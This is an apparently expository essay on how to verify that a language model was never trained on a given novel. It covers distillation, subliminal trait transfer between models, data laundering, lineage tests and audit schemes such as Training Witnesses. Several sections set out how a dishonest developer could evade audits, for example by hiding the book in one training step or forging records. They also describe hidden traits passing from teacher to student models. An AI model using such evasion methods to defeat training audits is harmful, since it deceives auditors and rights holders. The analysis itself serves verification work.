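Software engineers already have a working model for this. In a hermetic build, which turns source code into a finished program, they declare every input by its hash, including the compiler and all libraries, and run the build in isolation with no network access. If a step tries to read an undeclared file, the build fails.

Even careful engineers miss inputs. According to Wilde and colleagues, common reasons that two builds of the same code differ include the time of day, the name of the folder, and the order in which the disk returned the files. Engineers find these undeclared paths into the finished program because a build is easy to repeat, and a difference of even one byte shows that they missed something.

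Training on a fixed dataset can be hermetic in the same sense, with the declared files mounted and the network off. But repeating a run of a million steps to compare results is far too expensive for most verifiers, and the results would often differ slightly. Suliman and colleagues explain that the software tunes itself to the machine and may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Such differences could mask the effect of training on an undeclared novel, so the developer has to keep undeclared inputs out during the run. Reinforcement learning with live tools cannot be hermetic, so the verifier has to rely entirely on the log.

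### Why the weights cannot replace the record

A verifier cannot, in general, work out what a model was trained on by examining its finished weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, writing down a training set of 15 trillion tokens takes about 250 trillion bits, while 70 billion weights at 16 bits each take about 1.1 trillion bits. There are vastly more possible training sets than possible models, so a given training program must turn enormous numbers of different training sets into the same weights.

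Most of those training sets are gibberish, and the counting argument does not help anyone find a believable one that omits the novel. In 2021, Thudi and colleagues made the problem more concrete while studying machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of someone's data from a model after that person asks for its deletion. Many researchers judged success by how close the weights came to those of a model trained without the data. Thudi and colleagues objected that a company could pass this test without changing anything, if training on a dataset without that person's data would have produced the weights it already had.

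They called two datasets forgeable if either could account for the same sequence of checkpoints, up to a small error at each step. Their substitute batches worked because different sets of examples can have nearly the same average effect. They also proved that if two datasets come from the same source, the chance of finding a good substitute approaches certainty as batches grow. They concluded that even the full sequence of checkpoints cannot prove that certain data was absent. The company can only show that it followed a particular procedure, which an auditor must be able to check.

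Later work suggests that forging is much harder in practice than it first seemed. Some researchers argued that a verifier should accept no error, since the same computation on the same machine gives the same result, and that known forgeries always leave some error. Suliman and colleagues consider that standard too strict when the original machines are no longer available. But their measurements also suggested that forging is difficult, and they conjecture that an exact forgery from valid examples may be computationally infeasible even for quite simple models.

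*The Measure of Deception* supports this with a bound on how many substitutes exist. If the verifier tolerates an error of $\epsilon$, the share of possible data points that would serve as a substitute shrinks roughly like

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values that describe a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 100, making the tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. The mathematics treats data as continuous, however, while text consists of separate tokens, so it is not clear how well the bound carries over to a language model. And a forger would search for a substitute rather than wait to draw one at random.

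These results don't help a verifier who has only the weights, but they suggest that a detailed record is hard to fake, especially if the developer had to commit to it early. Choi and colleagues have the developer fix the order of the data before training, so it can't search for a convenient batch afterwards. A gate that commits to every batch as it arrives has much the same effect if no batch bypasses it.

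## Data that arrives through other models

Even if the developer's gate worked perfectly and a search of the log finds no trace of the novel, the book may still have influenced the new model through older ones. Developers rarely build a model without using older models. They start from older models' weights, train on older models' answers, and use older models to write, rewrite, select or grade the training data. If one of those models was trained on the novel, the log of the new run shows only what was passed on from that model, which may look nothing like a novel.

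### Inherited weights

When a developer starts from someone else's checkpoint, the data used to train that checkpoint also shapes the new model. A claim that the model was never trained on a particular corpus therefore has to cover the checkpoint's whole training history, as with Apertus 1.5.

Developers sometimes copy only part of a model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced the layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B back to those of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had cut down to make it. They also found weights from Mistral 7B in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a different design. Nobody can tell from a few copied layers how much of a book came with them, so anyone claiming that a model was never trained on a corpus should treat a partial copy like a full one.

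### Teachers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student learns either from text the teacher generated or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information.

If the teacher outputs a page of the novel, a search of the log will find it. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, studied whether traces of a teacher's training data reach a student that wasn't trained on it. They split 11,000 instructions and answers into two halves, trained teachers on one half, and distilled them into students using only the other. They then ran tests that guess whether a model was trained on a given record. A test's score is how often it ranks a real training record above an unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best tests scored 0.93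 to 0.98 on the teachers. On the students, scores for the teachers' records still ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

The students also reproduced 11.35% of the samples that their teachers had memorized. Some of these may have been easy to guess, since extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied text, where answers tend to be short.

Exact passages seem to pass from teacher to student much less often in ordinary web text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found 1,955 passages that a teacher had memorized but that a smaller model trained without a teacher had not. A student of the same size as the smaller model memorized only 18 of them, about 0.9%. The student had trained on the same passages as its teacher, so the experiment doesn't isolate the teacher's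 contribution, but it suggests that text from an obscure novel would rarely pass to a student word for word. Students that learned from teacher-written text memorized 2.7 times as many teacher-specific passages as students that learned from the teacher's probabilities.

A claim that a model was not trained on a corpus should also cover the model's teachers. Otherwise, the student's developer could truthfully make that claim about the novel because the student's own training run never processed it. Anyone could do the same with a pirated library by training a teacher on it and releasing only the student.

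### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They filter the answers to remove explicit mentions of cats and fine-tune a student on them. The student then often names cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

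In their experiments, the transfer worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. The mathematical reason they gave is that if the student starts from the teacher's initial weights, then under suitable conditions training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

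Later experiments weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common and compared each student with control students taught by unbiased teachers. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in that preference among those students.

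| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

When student models learned from probabilities instead of number lists, a preference for bears passed to them in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that transfer is strongest when the models share a base model, and there is decent evidence that it can also happen when they don't.

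Filtering fails because there may be no suspicious line to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In one model family, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so the preference lay in how often ordinary numbers appeared across thousands of lists. In a second family, they produced 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompts probably mattered more.

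Passing on a liking for cats is very different from passing on the contents of a novel. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came closer to the latter by testing whether a student could acquire information it had no other way of getting. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters, then had it continue lists of words and answer general questions. They removed digits and task-related words and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38 and a simple linear formula 0.27. A student trained on the teacher's text alone scored 0, though it did learn to answer in the right format.

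Training on text alone strengthened a skill that the student model already had. After the student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained nothing. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

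Even at 16 bits per parameter, the random network amounts to less than 7,000 bits, and the student recovered only part of it. A well-compressed novel of 130,000 tokens takes roughly 400,000 bits. A whole novel therefore seems very unlikely to pass through unrelated text, but traces of its style or subject might.

Finding no match in the record therefore rules out the novel's text but not the influence of a teacher model that had trained on it. The record needs to name the model that wrote each machine-written passage and include any probabilities used in training. In one form of distillation that Tang and colleagues used, the student writes all the training text and the teacher only supplies probabilities, so a log of the text would contain none of the teacher's words.

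More sophisticated searches can find some hidden traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used the student's base model to search for an instruction that would make a set of number lists most probable. The instruction named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for hidden biases in filtered text by comparing its meaning with that of clean text. When they knew the teacher model, their guesses at the topic had a correlation of 0.83 with the truth, compared with 0.46 when they did not. Both methods look for one strong bias that a few words can describe, which is much easier to find than a faint trace of one book among millions.

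### Writers and rewriters

A model that writes textbooks or exercises for training acts as a teacher, and can pass on what it learned from its own training data. A model that rewrites existing documents adds a second route, because the novel can be among the documents it receives. The new model could then learn from the novel even if the rewriter was never trained on it. The developer therefore has to log the rewriter's inputs as well as its outputs.

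Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia articles in a lyrical style and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the result. Five standard tests for training data, applied to the original articles, scored 0.97 to 1.00 on a model trained on those articles but 0.52 to 0.60, close to chance, on the model trained on the rewrites. Li and colleagues recovered some of the signal by guessing the rewriting style and testing the model on similar rewrites.

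A developer who has a model rewrite a novel and then trains on the result has clearly used the novel, and a claim of "not trained on" should rule this out. A two-line plot summary is a harder case because the same facts appear in reviews. The developer should say how much rewriting the claim covers. That scope also determines how a search must match rewritten text.

### Selectors and graders

A model that only chooses between texts can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge model, instructed to love a certain animal, picked the best and worst of the five, and the researchers trained the student on these choices. The student's preference for the animal rose, and it fell when they swapped the labels. The effect varied by animal and was weakest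 for pandas. The judge and student were copies of the same small model.

Magistrali and colleagues count one bit of information per label. Choosing the best and worst of five can convey up to 4.3 bits, so their largest training sets of 30,000 choices could carry at most about 130,000 bits, a third of a compressed novel. A filter that keeps or drops each of a billion documents could in principle carry far more, but it will convey almost nothing about a book's text unless someone designed it to encode the book.

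A grading model trained on the novel is like the contractor who has read it, except that a developer can trace the model's training history. A strict claim should therefore cover the models used as selectors and graders. A novelist might reasonably accept a claim that openly leaves them out, but a biosecurity official probably should not, because a grader that rewards correct answers about dangerous viruses teaches the subject to the model it grades.

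### Adobe Firefly

When Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its database of hundreds of millions of licensed images. It promoted Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to competitors such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the internet. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, some from those competitors.

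AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training data, according to Adobe, iMore reported. That figure covers all generators, so Midjourney's share is unknown. Adobe Stock sellers had to label AI-generated pictures but did not have to name the generator, Entrepreneur reported. Adobe could therefore count these images but not list the models that made them.

Adobe replied that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the small subset made with AI, goes through rigorous moderation, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'*. Moderators can reject a picture that shows a famous cartoon character, but they can't tell from a picture what its generator was trained on. In a comment reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor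 of copyright and advertising law, said that the AI images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, but that they undermined the idea that it was unique.

Adobe's statement about licences may well have been accurate, since contributors had licensed these pictures too. But an artist who wanted assurance that her scraped work had not influenced Firefly also needed a claim about Midjourney's training data, which Adobe could not make.

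### The recursive rule

Let $A(M)$ be the claim of absence for a model $M$, and let $N(M)$ be the narrower statement that nothing from the excluded corpus entered $M$'s own training run, either directly or as material that another model rewrote for it. Then

$$A(M) = N(M) \wedge A(P_1) \wedge \dots \wedge A(P_k)$$

where $P_1$ to $P_k$ are all the ancestor models whose weights or outputs the developer used. The same rule applies to each of them in turn, until it reaches models that started from random weights and had no help from others. A model that trains on its own earlier answers needs no extra term, because the induction over training steps already covers its earlier states.

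Almost nobody who trains on recent web pages can fully satisfy this rule. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, usually unlabeled, so the list of ancestor models has no clear end. A developer can train only on older text or state which ancestors its claim covers.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a similarly structured legal rule. Once a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, later models "principally derived" from its outputs or weights would be presumed tainted, and their developers would have to prove a clean lineage or rebuild them. The word "principally" makes the rule workable for courts, but it might exempt a model that took only 5% of its data from the infringing one. A developer claiming that a corpus was absent from training would still have to account for that 5%.

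Consider three generations:

- Model 1 belongs to another company, which published the weights but not the training data.
- Model 2 started from random weights. The developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens, of which Model 1 wrote 100 billion.
- Model 3 started from Model 2's weights. The developer trained it on 1 trillion more tokens, all written by people.

The developer logged both of its runs completely and found no trace of the novel in the 3 trillion tokens. That establishes $N$ for Models 2 and 3. But $A(3)$ requires $A(2)$, which requires $A(1)$, and the developer has no evidence for $A(1)$. It can say that neither of its runs processed the novel, but it cannot extend that claim to Model 1, which generated 5% of Model 2's data.

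A claim that stops at Model 1 is still worth something to the novelist, because if Model 1 had reproduced her book, the pages would be among the 100 billion tokens that the developer searched. If Model 2 had instead started from Model 1's weights, the same claim would be worth very little, because those weights might contain the whole novel. The developer therefore has to say which model was the last ancestor and how it contributed.

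The developer could also repair the lineage by retraining only part of it. If all of Model 1's text came in the last tenth of Model 2's training, the developer can return to the checkpoint before that point, repeat the last 200 billion tokens with other text in place of Model 1's, and then repeat all of Model 3's run. This takes 1.2 trillion tokens of training, compared with 3 trillion to repeat both runs in full.

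### Testing whether one model descends from another

A dishonest developer could leave Model 1 out of the family tree. Statistical tests can often detect an omitted ancestor if the verifier suspects that particular model.

The test by Zhu and colleagues needs the weights of both models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the model computes. Their order therefore comes from the random initial weights, and training normally preserves it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, units tend to pair with those in the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, so the test can give an exact p-value, the probability that a match this strong would arise by chance.

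Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including one whose descendant had trained on another 750 billion tokens. Even with no misses in 69 pairs, the true miss rate could be about 4%, or higher, since many of the pairs share a model. A developer can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units. A second version resists shuffling and also separated all the related pairs from the other 141, but it has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms.

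A verifier who can't get the weights may still be able to test whether one model descends from another, using the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The verifier needs the suspected ancestor's training data in its original order and must be able to query the newer model. Models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text, and their descendants inherit this pattern. If the ancestor's developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should not show the same pattern.

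Across 41 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of those six were above one in 100,000, and in those three the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. A version of the test needs only a few hundred tokens of text from the suspected descendant, but the verifier has to retrain part of the ancestor several times. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found strong evidence that a widely used research model had been trained on a dataset containing duplicates, although it was labelled as trained on the version with duplicates removed. This shows that the test can catch errors in a developer's account of its own data.

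A negative result is much less informative. It concerns only one suspected ancestor, and a verifier can't test against models it has never heard of or whose weights and data are secret. If the verifier has both models' weights and finds no sign of tampering, a negative result is good evidence that the newer model did not inherit that ancestor's weights. It does not show that the newer model wasn't trained on the ancestor's outputs, because Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent if its initial weights were independent.

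Teachers are easier to detect if their developers prepare for it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a teacher's outputs, leaves a detectable signature in students trained on those outputs. If a verifier finds no signature, that is evidence against the use of that teacher, but not against the use of teachers without a watermark.

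## Showing that the training record is complete and produced these weights

Recomputing the training can show whether a batch is missing from the training record, which reading the record alone can't. On the same hardware, the weights and optimizer state before a step, the batch and the update program fully determine the result. If a verifier starts from weights it trusts, recomputes every declared step and gets exactly the released weights, then no batch was left out, unless a declared batch was forged to have exactly the same effect as the real one. Later research suggests that finding such a forged batch is infeasible.

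Replaying the whole run would therefore show both that the record is complete and that it produced these weights. But it would take as much computation as the original training, which in the running example is about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, at the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Few verifiers could pay for this, so researchers have looked for ways to catch a lying developer by replaying only a small part of the run. Their methods work well against large lies, but hiding one novel among 15 trillion tokens is a very small lie.

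### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that convinces a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and checkpoints saved at regular intervals, and the verifier looks for signs that the checkpoints came from that data.

To stop the developer from rewriting the list of data afterwards, they derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

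$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items in the dataset, and $\circ$ joins strings together. The developer may choose the number $r$ to run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later deletes the novel from the list, or changes a single letter of it, the seed changes, and the starting weights and data order no longer match the checkpoints. But a developer who plans ahead can compute the seed from a list without the novel and add the novel during training.

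To check that the declared data really went in, the verifier uses the fact that models briefly overfit. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, it computes

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is the model's prediction error. $M$ jumps just after the model trains on $d$ and then slowly fades. Choi and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and more clearly in a model with a billion. A verifier who tests 1% of the data in this way spends about 1.3% of the computation that the training took. In simulations the test exposed developers who had skipped declared data, who had spliced two unrelated runs together, or who had invented checkpoints by averaging real ones.

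The test can't expose additions that the verifier doesn't know about, but a verifier checking for one named novel could run the test on that book at every checkpoint. Choi and colleagues did not try this. It might work if the developer saved a checkpoint soon after training on the novel. But the effect is weaker near the end of training, and a developer who wants to hide the novel can choose when to train on it.

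Extra data also pushes neighbouring checkpoints further apart, which may prompt the verifier to replay that stretch. The smallest addition in the experiments was computer code amounting to 5% of a stretch of 1,000 steps, or about 25 million tokens, roughly 190 times the length of the novel. A developer can also hide the extra distance by leaving out as much declared text as it adds. Choi and colleagues expected that a check that uses far less compute than training would almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few items.

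### How Training Witnesses records a run

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, moves the replay into the training run. A separate checking program runs on the developer's own machines and does the following at every step:

1. It fingerprints the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. The developer's code trains on the batch, and the checking program fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state.
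3. It computes a pseudo-random number from everything recorded so far. If the number falls below a threshold, it replays the step. In the main experiments this happened for 1% of steps.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update program on the declared batch, and compares the result with what the developer's code produced.
5. It signs the entry together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

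The random number depends on the fingerprints from both before and after a step, so the developer can't learn whether the step will be replayed until it has committed to what it did in that step. The chain of hashes prevents anyone from removing or reordering entries. When the developer releases a model, the verifier fingerprints the released weights and looks for a match in the record.

The program takes an ordinary hash of each batch to fix its exact contents. It also hashes every short run of tokens in the batch, so that someone can later look up a particular passage.

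The weights need a faster method, because hashing billions of numbers at every step would take too long. The checking program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, much narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the result:

$$r = \theta Q$$

The weight sketch is the product $\theta Q$, where the $l$ columns of $Q$ point in random directions. Changing one row of $\theta$ by $\delta$ leaves the sketch the same only when $\delta Q = 0$, which requires changing at least $l + 1$ weights in that row. Changing more weights makes the edit easier to catch in a replay, because the replay also compares one weight chosen at random.

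The checking program also records a hash of the compiled update program and measures its size, because an update program that contained the training text could train on it without reading it from a batch. A size limit rules out a large collection of text, but a well-compressed novel is only about 50 kilobytes and could fit inside a compiled program, so the verifier should also inspect the program's contents.

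Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation in training), the system took at most 1.19 times the normal training time and 1.11 times the memory. They report that the overhead grows fairly smoothly with model size in this range. The model in the running example is 35 times larger than their largest and would need thousands of GPUs, so its overhead is unknown.

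The researchers then secretly added, swapped and removed training text. By replaying 1% of training steps, the system caught these changes almost every time when they were large enough to poison the model (plant unwanted behaviour in it). The researchers call the secret use of undeclared data an "inclusion attack". A claim that a corpus was absent from training is credible only if the record can withstand such attacks.

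### One novel in a million steps

Call a step false if the model trained on something other than the recorded batch. If the checking program replays each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $k$ steps are false, then

$$\text{detection} = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The table applies this to the novel of 130,000 tokens.

| How the developer adds the novel | False steps | Detection if 1% of steps are replayed | Detection if 10% are replayed |
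|---|---|---|---|
| All in one step | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens per step | 32 | 28% | 97% |
| 2,000 tokens per step | 65 | 48% | 99.9% |
| About 430 tokens per step | 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The developer chooses how many training steps contain the novel, and one who wants to hide it will put it all in a single step. The probability of detection then equals $p$, the fraction of steps replayed, so a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching the developer has to replay 95% of the run.

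The good results in *Training Witnesses* are consistent with this, because Liu and Sharma spread their secret changes evenly over the run, which creates many false steps. The detection rates they measured matched their formula almost exactly, which is decent evidence for it. But the same formula predicts that a developer who puts the whole novel into a single step will escape detection 99% of the time.

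The more training a developer hides, the more likely replay is to catch it. About 115 novels of this length fit into one batch. If all of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, the torrented collection, were this long, secretly training on them would take around 1,700 false steps, even if the developer packed them as tightly as possible. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of escaping detection is less than one in 20 million. A clean result therefore practically rules out secret use of the whole collection, but it is almost no evidence about any single book in it. A verifier who initially saw a 10% chance that the developer had hidden the novel in one step should still see a 9.9% chance after a clean result.

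A small chance of detection can deter a developer from cheating, even though it proves little. If getting caught would cost more than 99 times what the novel is worth to the developer, a 1% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average. This might reassure a court somewhat, but the argument relies on the developer's motives, so it fails if somebody added the novel by mistake.

The formula also assumes that the checking program picks steps one at a time. If it instead replays blocks of 1,000 consecutive steps from saved checkpoints, $k$ is the number of false blocks. A developer could then put 300 false steps in one block and lower its risk of being caught from 95% to 1%.

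Replay has to be exact, or nearly so. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026), a study of how to certify privacy-protecting training, points out that any difference a verifier tolerates between two honest computations also gives a dishonest developer room for small manipulations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable added 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. But developers often split each layer's calculations among several GPUs when training larger models, and the settings that keep those calculations exactly repeatable currently reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%.

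### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove a limit on how often a false record can pass. If at least $k$ steps are false, then, leaving aside the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography,

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le \bar\epsilon^{\,k}, \qquad \bar\epsilon = \max\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N},\; 1 - p\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that an edit can change without changing the sketch. Because $g$ is far smaller than $N$, the other term is larger than $1 - p$ and sets the limit. If $\bar\epsilon$ were $1 - p$ instead, this would be the formula behind the table. If $g$ were 100 in a model with 70 billion weights, replaying 1% of steps would guarantee only about a one in 70 billion chance of catching a single false step.

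In this worst case, the developer changes only the weights, in a way that leaves the sketch the same, and keeps the optimizer state exactly as declared. A replay can then catch the change only if the one weight it picks at random to compare is one that changed. With the optimizers that developers normally use for large models, training on an undeclared batch also changes the running averages in the optimizer state. A replay compares that state in full, so the developer gets past a false step with a probability of at most $1 - p$. The table therefore holds for a developer who trains on the novel in the usual way, but not for one who trains on it elsewhere and then adds a change to the weights designed to leave the sketch the same.

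Liu and Sharma tried to produce such changes on the 100-million-weight model, using full knowledge of the sketch. The sketch exposed every attempt they report. The harder they worked to hide a change, the less they could alter the model's behaviour on the chosen text without harming its behaviour elsewhere. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and cover only the attacks that two researchers thought of.

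One of their supporting arguments seems wrong. They say that if 1% of steps are replayed, a developer who keeps retraining until the replays miss every false step would need 100 full training runs on average. But with one false step, the developer has a 99% chance of passing the first time. The real limit on retries is a rule that the verifier registers one attempt per run and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Training runs that last for months sometimes crash, so a practical system would need exceptions to that rule, and a developer could then cause a crash when it wanted to abandon a run.

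### The starting weights and the sealed program

The training record can't show what happened before its first entry. In *Training Witnesses*, the verifier receives the starting weights and optimizer state, and Liu and Sharma assume that a developer can't hide unlimited information there without the verifier noticing. This assumption gives little protection when the corpus is a single novel, because nobody can detect a book by inspecting billions of weights. The verifier therefore still needs either a committed random seed for the starting weights or the full training record of any ancestor model.

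The system also depends on the developer being unable to imitate the checking program. A developer that could do so could work out whether a false step would be replayed and, if so, alter the entry slightly and check again. With 1% of steps replayed, it would rarely need more than one or two tries.

Obscuring the program's code hides its secret keys, but some of the checks run in the same Python process as the developer's own code. Liu and Sharma describe their protection of that process as best-effort. They gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a valid record, which it had not managed to do after eight hours. They don't claim that this test amounts to a professional security audit, and a company with a valuable model at stake would try for much longer. For their proofs, they instead assume a virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof of its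 own work, which is stronger but slower.

The secret is unnecessary if the verifier chooses the steps after training has finished. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to intermediate results during training, before it can know which ones will be checked. Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and a secure processor recomputes them.

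One copy of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of a million training steps would take 140 petabytes, and the optimizer state would add more. A developer would have to save copies less often and recompute the steps in between from the nearest earlier copy.

A fabricated run is harder to rule out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who supplies every commitment might invent a consistent set for computations that never took place. They propose that an auditor attach devices to the cables between the machines to hash the passing traffic. The developer would then have to show that the declared training produces the same traffic. These devices can't detect anything that stays inside a single machine, and nobody has built the system yet.

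### Training inside secure hardware

A secure processor avoids the need for sampling, but the verifier has to trust the chip. If a launch measurement shows that the right program is running, and that program logs every batch it reads, then a novel hidden in one step is certain to appear in the log, whereas sampling would have a 1% chance of finding it.

PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, works this way. It runs the training in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own security features. The signed statement for a training run covers the hashes of the dataset, settings and finished weights, as well as the model's architecture, the tokenizer and NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU.

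Data preparation and fine-tuning have their own statements. The preparation statement links a hash of the raw text to a hash of the cleaned text, and the fine-tuning statement includes a hash of the starting model. A verifier can chain these statements together whenever the output of one matches the input of the next. In principle, the chain could run from the raw text to the released model.

Someone still has to search the text for the novel, or the developer has to supply a non-membership proof.

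The measurements add little to training time. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a collection of books, the measurements made training take 0.014% longer if the dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.61% longer if the program read it from disk record by record. Fine-tuning models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.27% longer. The baseline runs also used secure mode, so these figures exclude any slowdown from secure mode itself.

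The difficulty is scale. A single GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 500 years to train the model in the running example. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. PAL\*M used one H100 and leaves proofs of training on many machines to future work.

Developers can now buy hardware that protects training across several GPUs, but only in the newest generation. Ge and colleagues write that full protection of both processors and GPUs exists only on recent platforms such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200. The H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, and older chips such as the A100 have no such protection. Using secure processors without GPUs is hardly practical, since it made training language models 8 to 9.2 times slower in Ge and colleagues' tests. A developer who plans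 a new run on new chips could therefore try secure training today, but that would go well beyond what PAL\*M has demonstrated. A model trained on A100s three years ago can never have this kind of evidence. Researchers have also shown physical attacks on secure processors, a particular worry when the developer owns the machines.

Ge and colleagues propose a compromise for older chips. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculation, while a secure processor keeps the weights and optimizer state and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of language models. They designed the system to catch developers who cheat in 50 or more steps, because in their experiments cheating in fewer steps gave a developer little or no benefit and leaked no measurable extra private information. That threshold makes sense for differential privacy, but it is too high for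 proving that the novel was never used, because a single step of training on it would make the claim false and could go unnoticed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer convince a verifier that every declared step followed the rules, without sampling, trusting a chip maker or disclosing the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one for fine-tuning that fails if the developer swaps in an example from outside the permitted dataset. The obstacle is computing time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, takes two to four minutes on a powerful GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a million steps would take four to eight years of GPU time, and full training steps need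 much more computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. They instead prove how well the finished model predicts text that an auditor picks, which doesn't establish what the developer trained it on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools that regulators might use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more hopeful, estimating that a working demonstration for large models is about 36 months away if researchers can solve 13 open problems. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared computation and could not show that the developer never ran another. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) addresses the separate task of showing that a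 data centre is not secretly training something else. The novelist may not need that, since an undeclared run matters to her only if its weights or text reach the released model.

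## Searching the record for the excluded corpus

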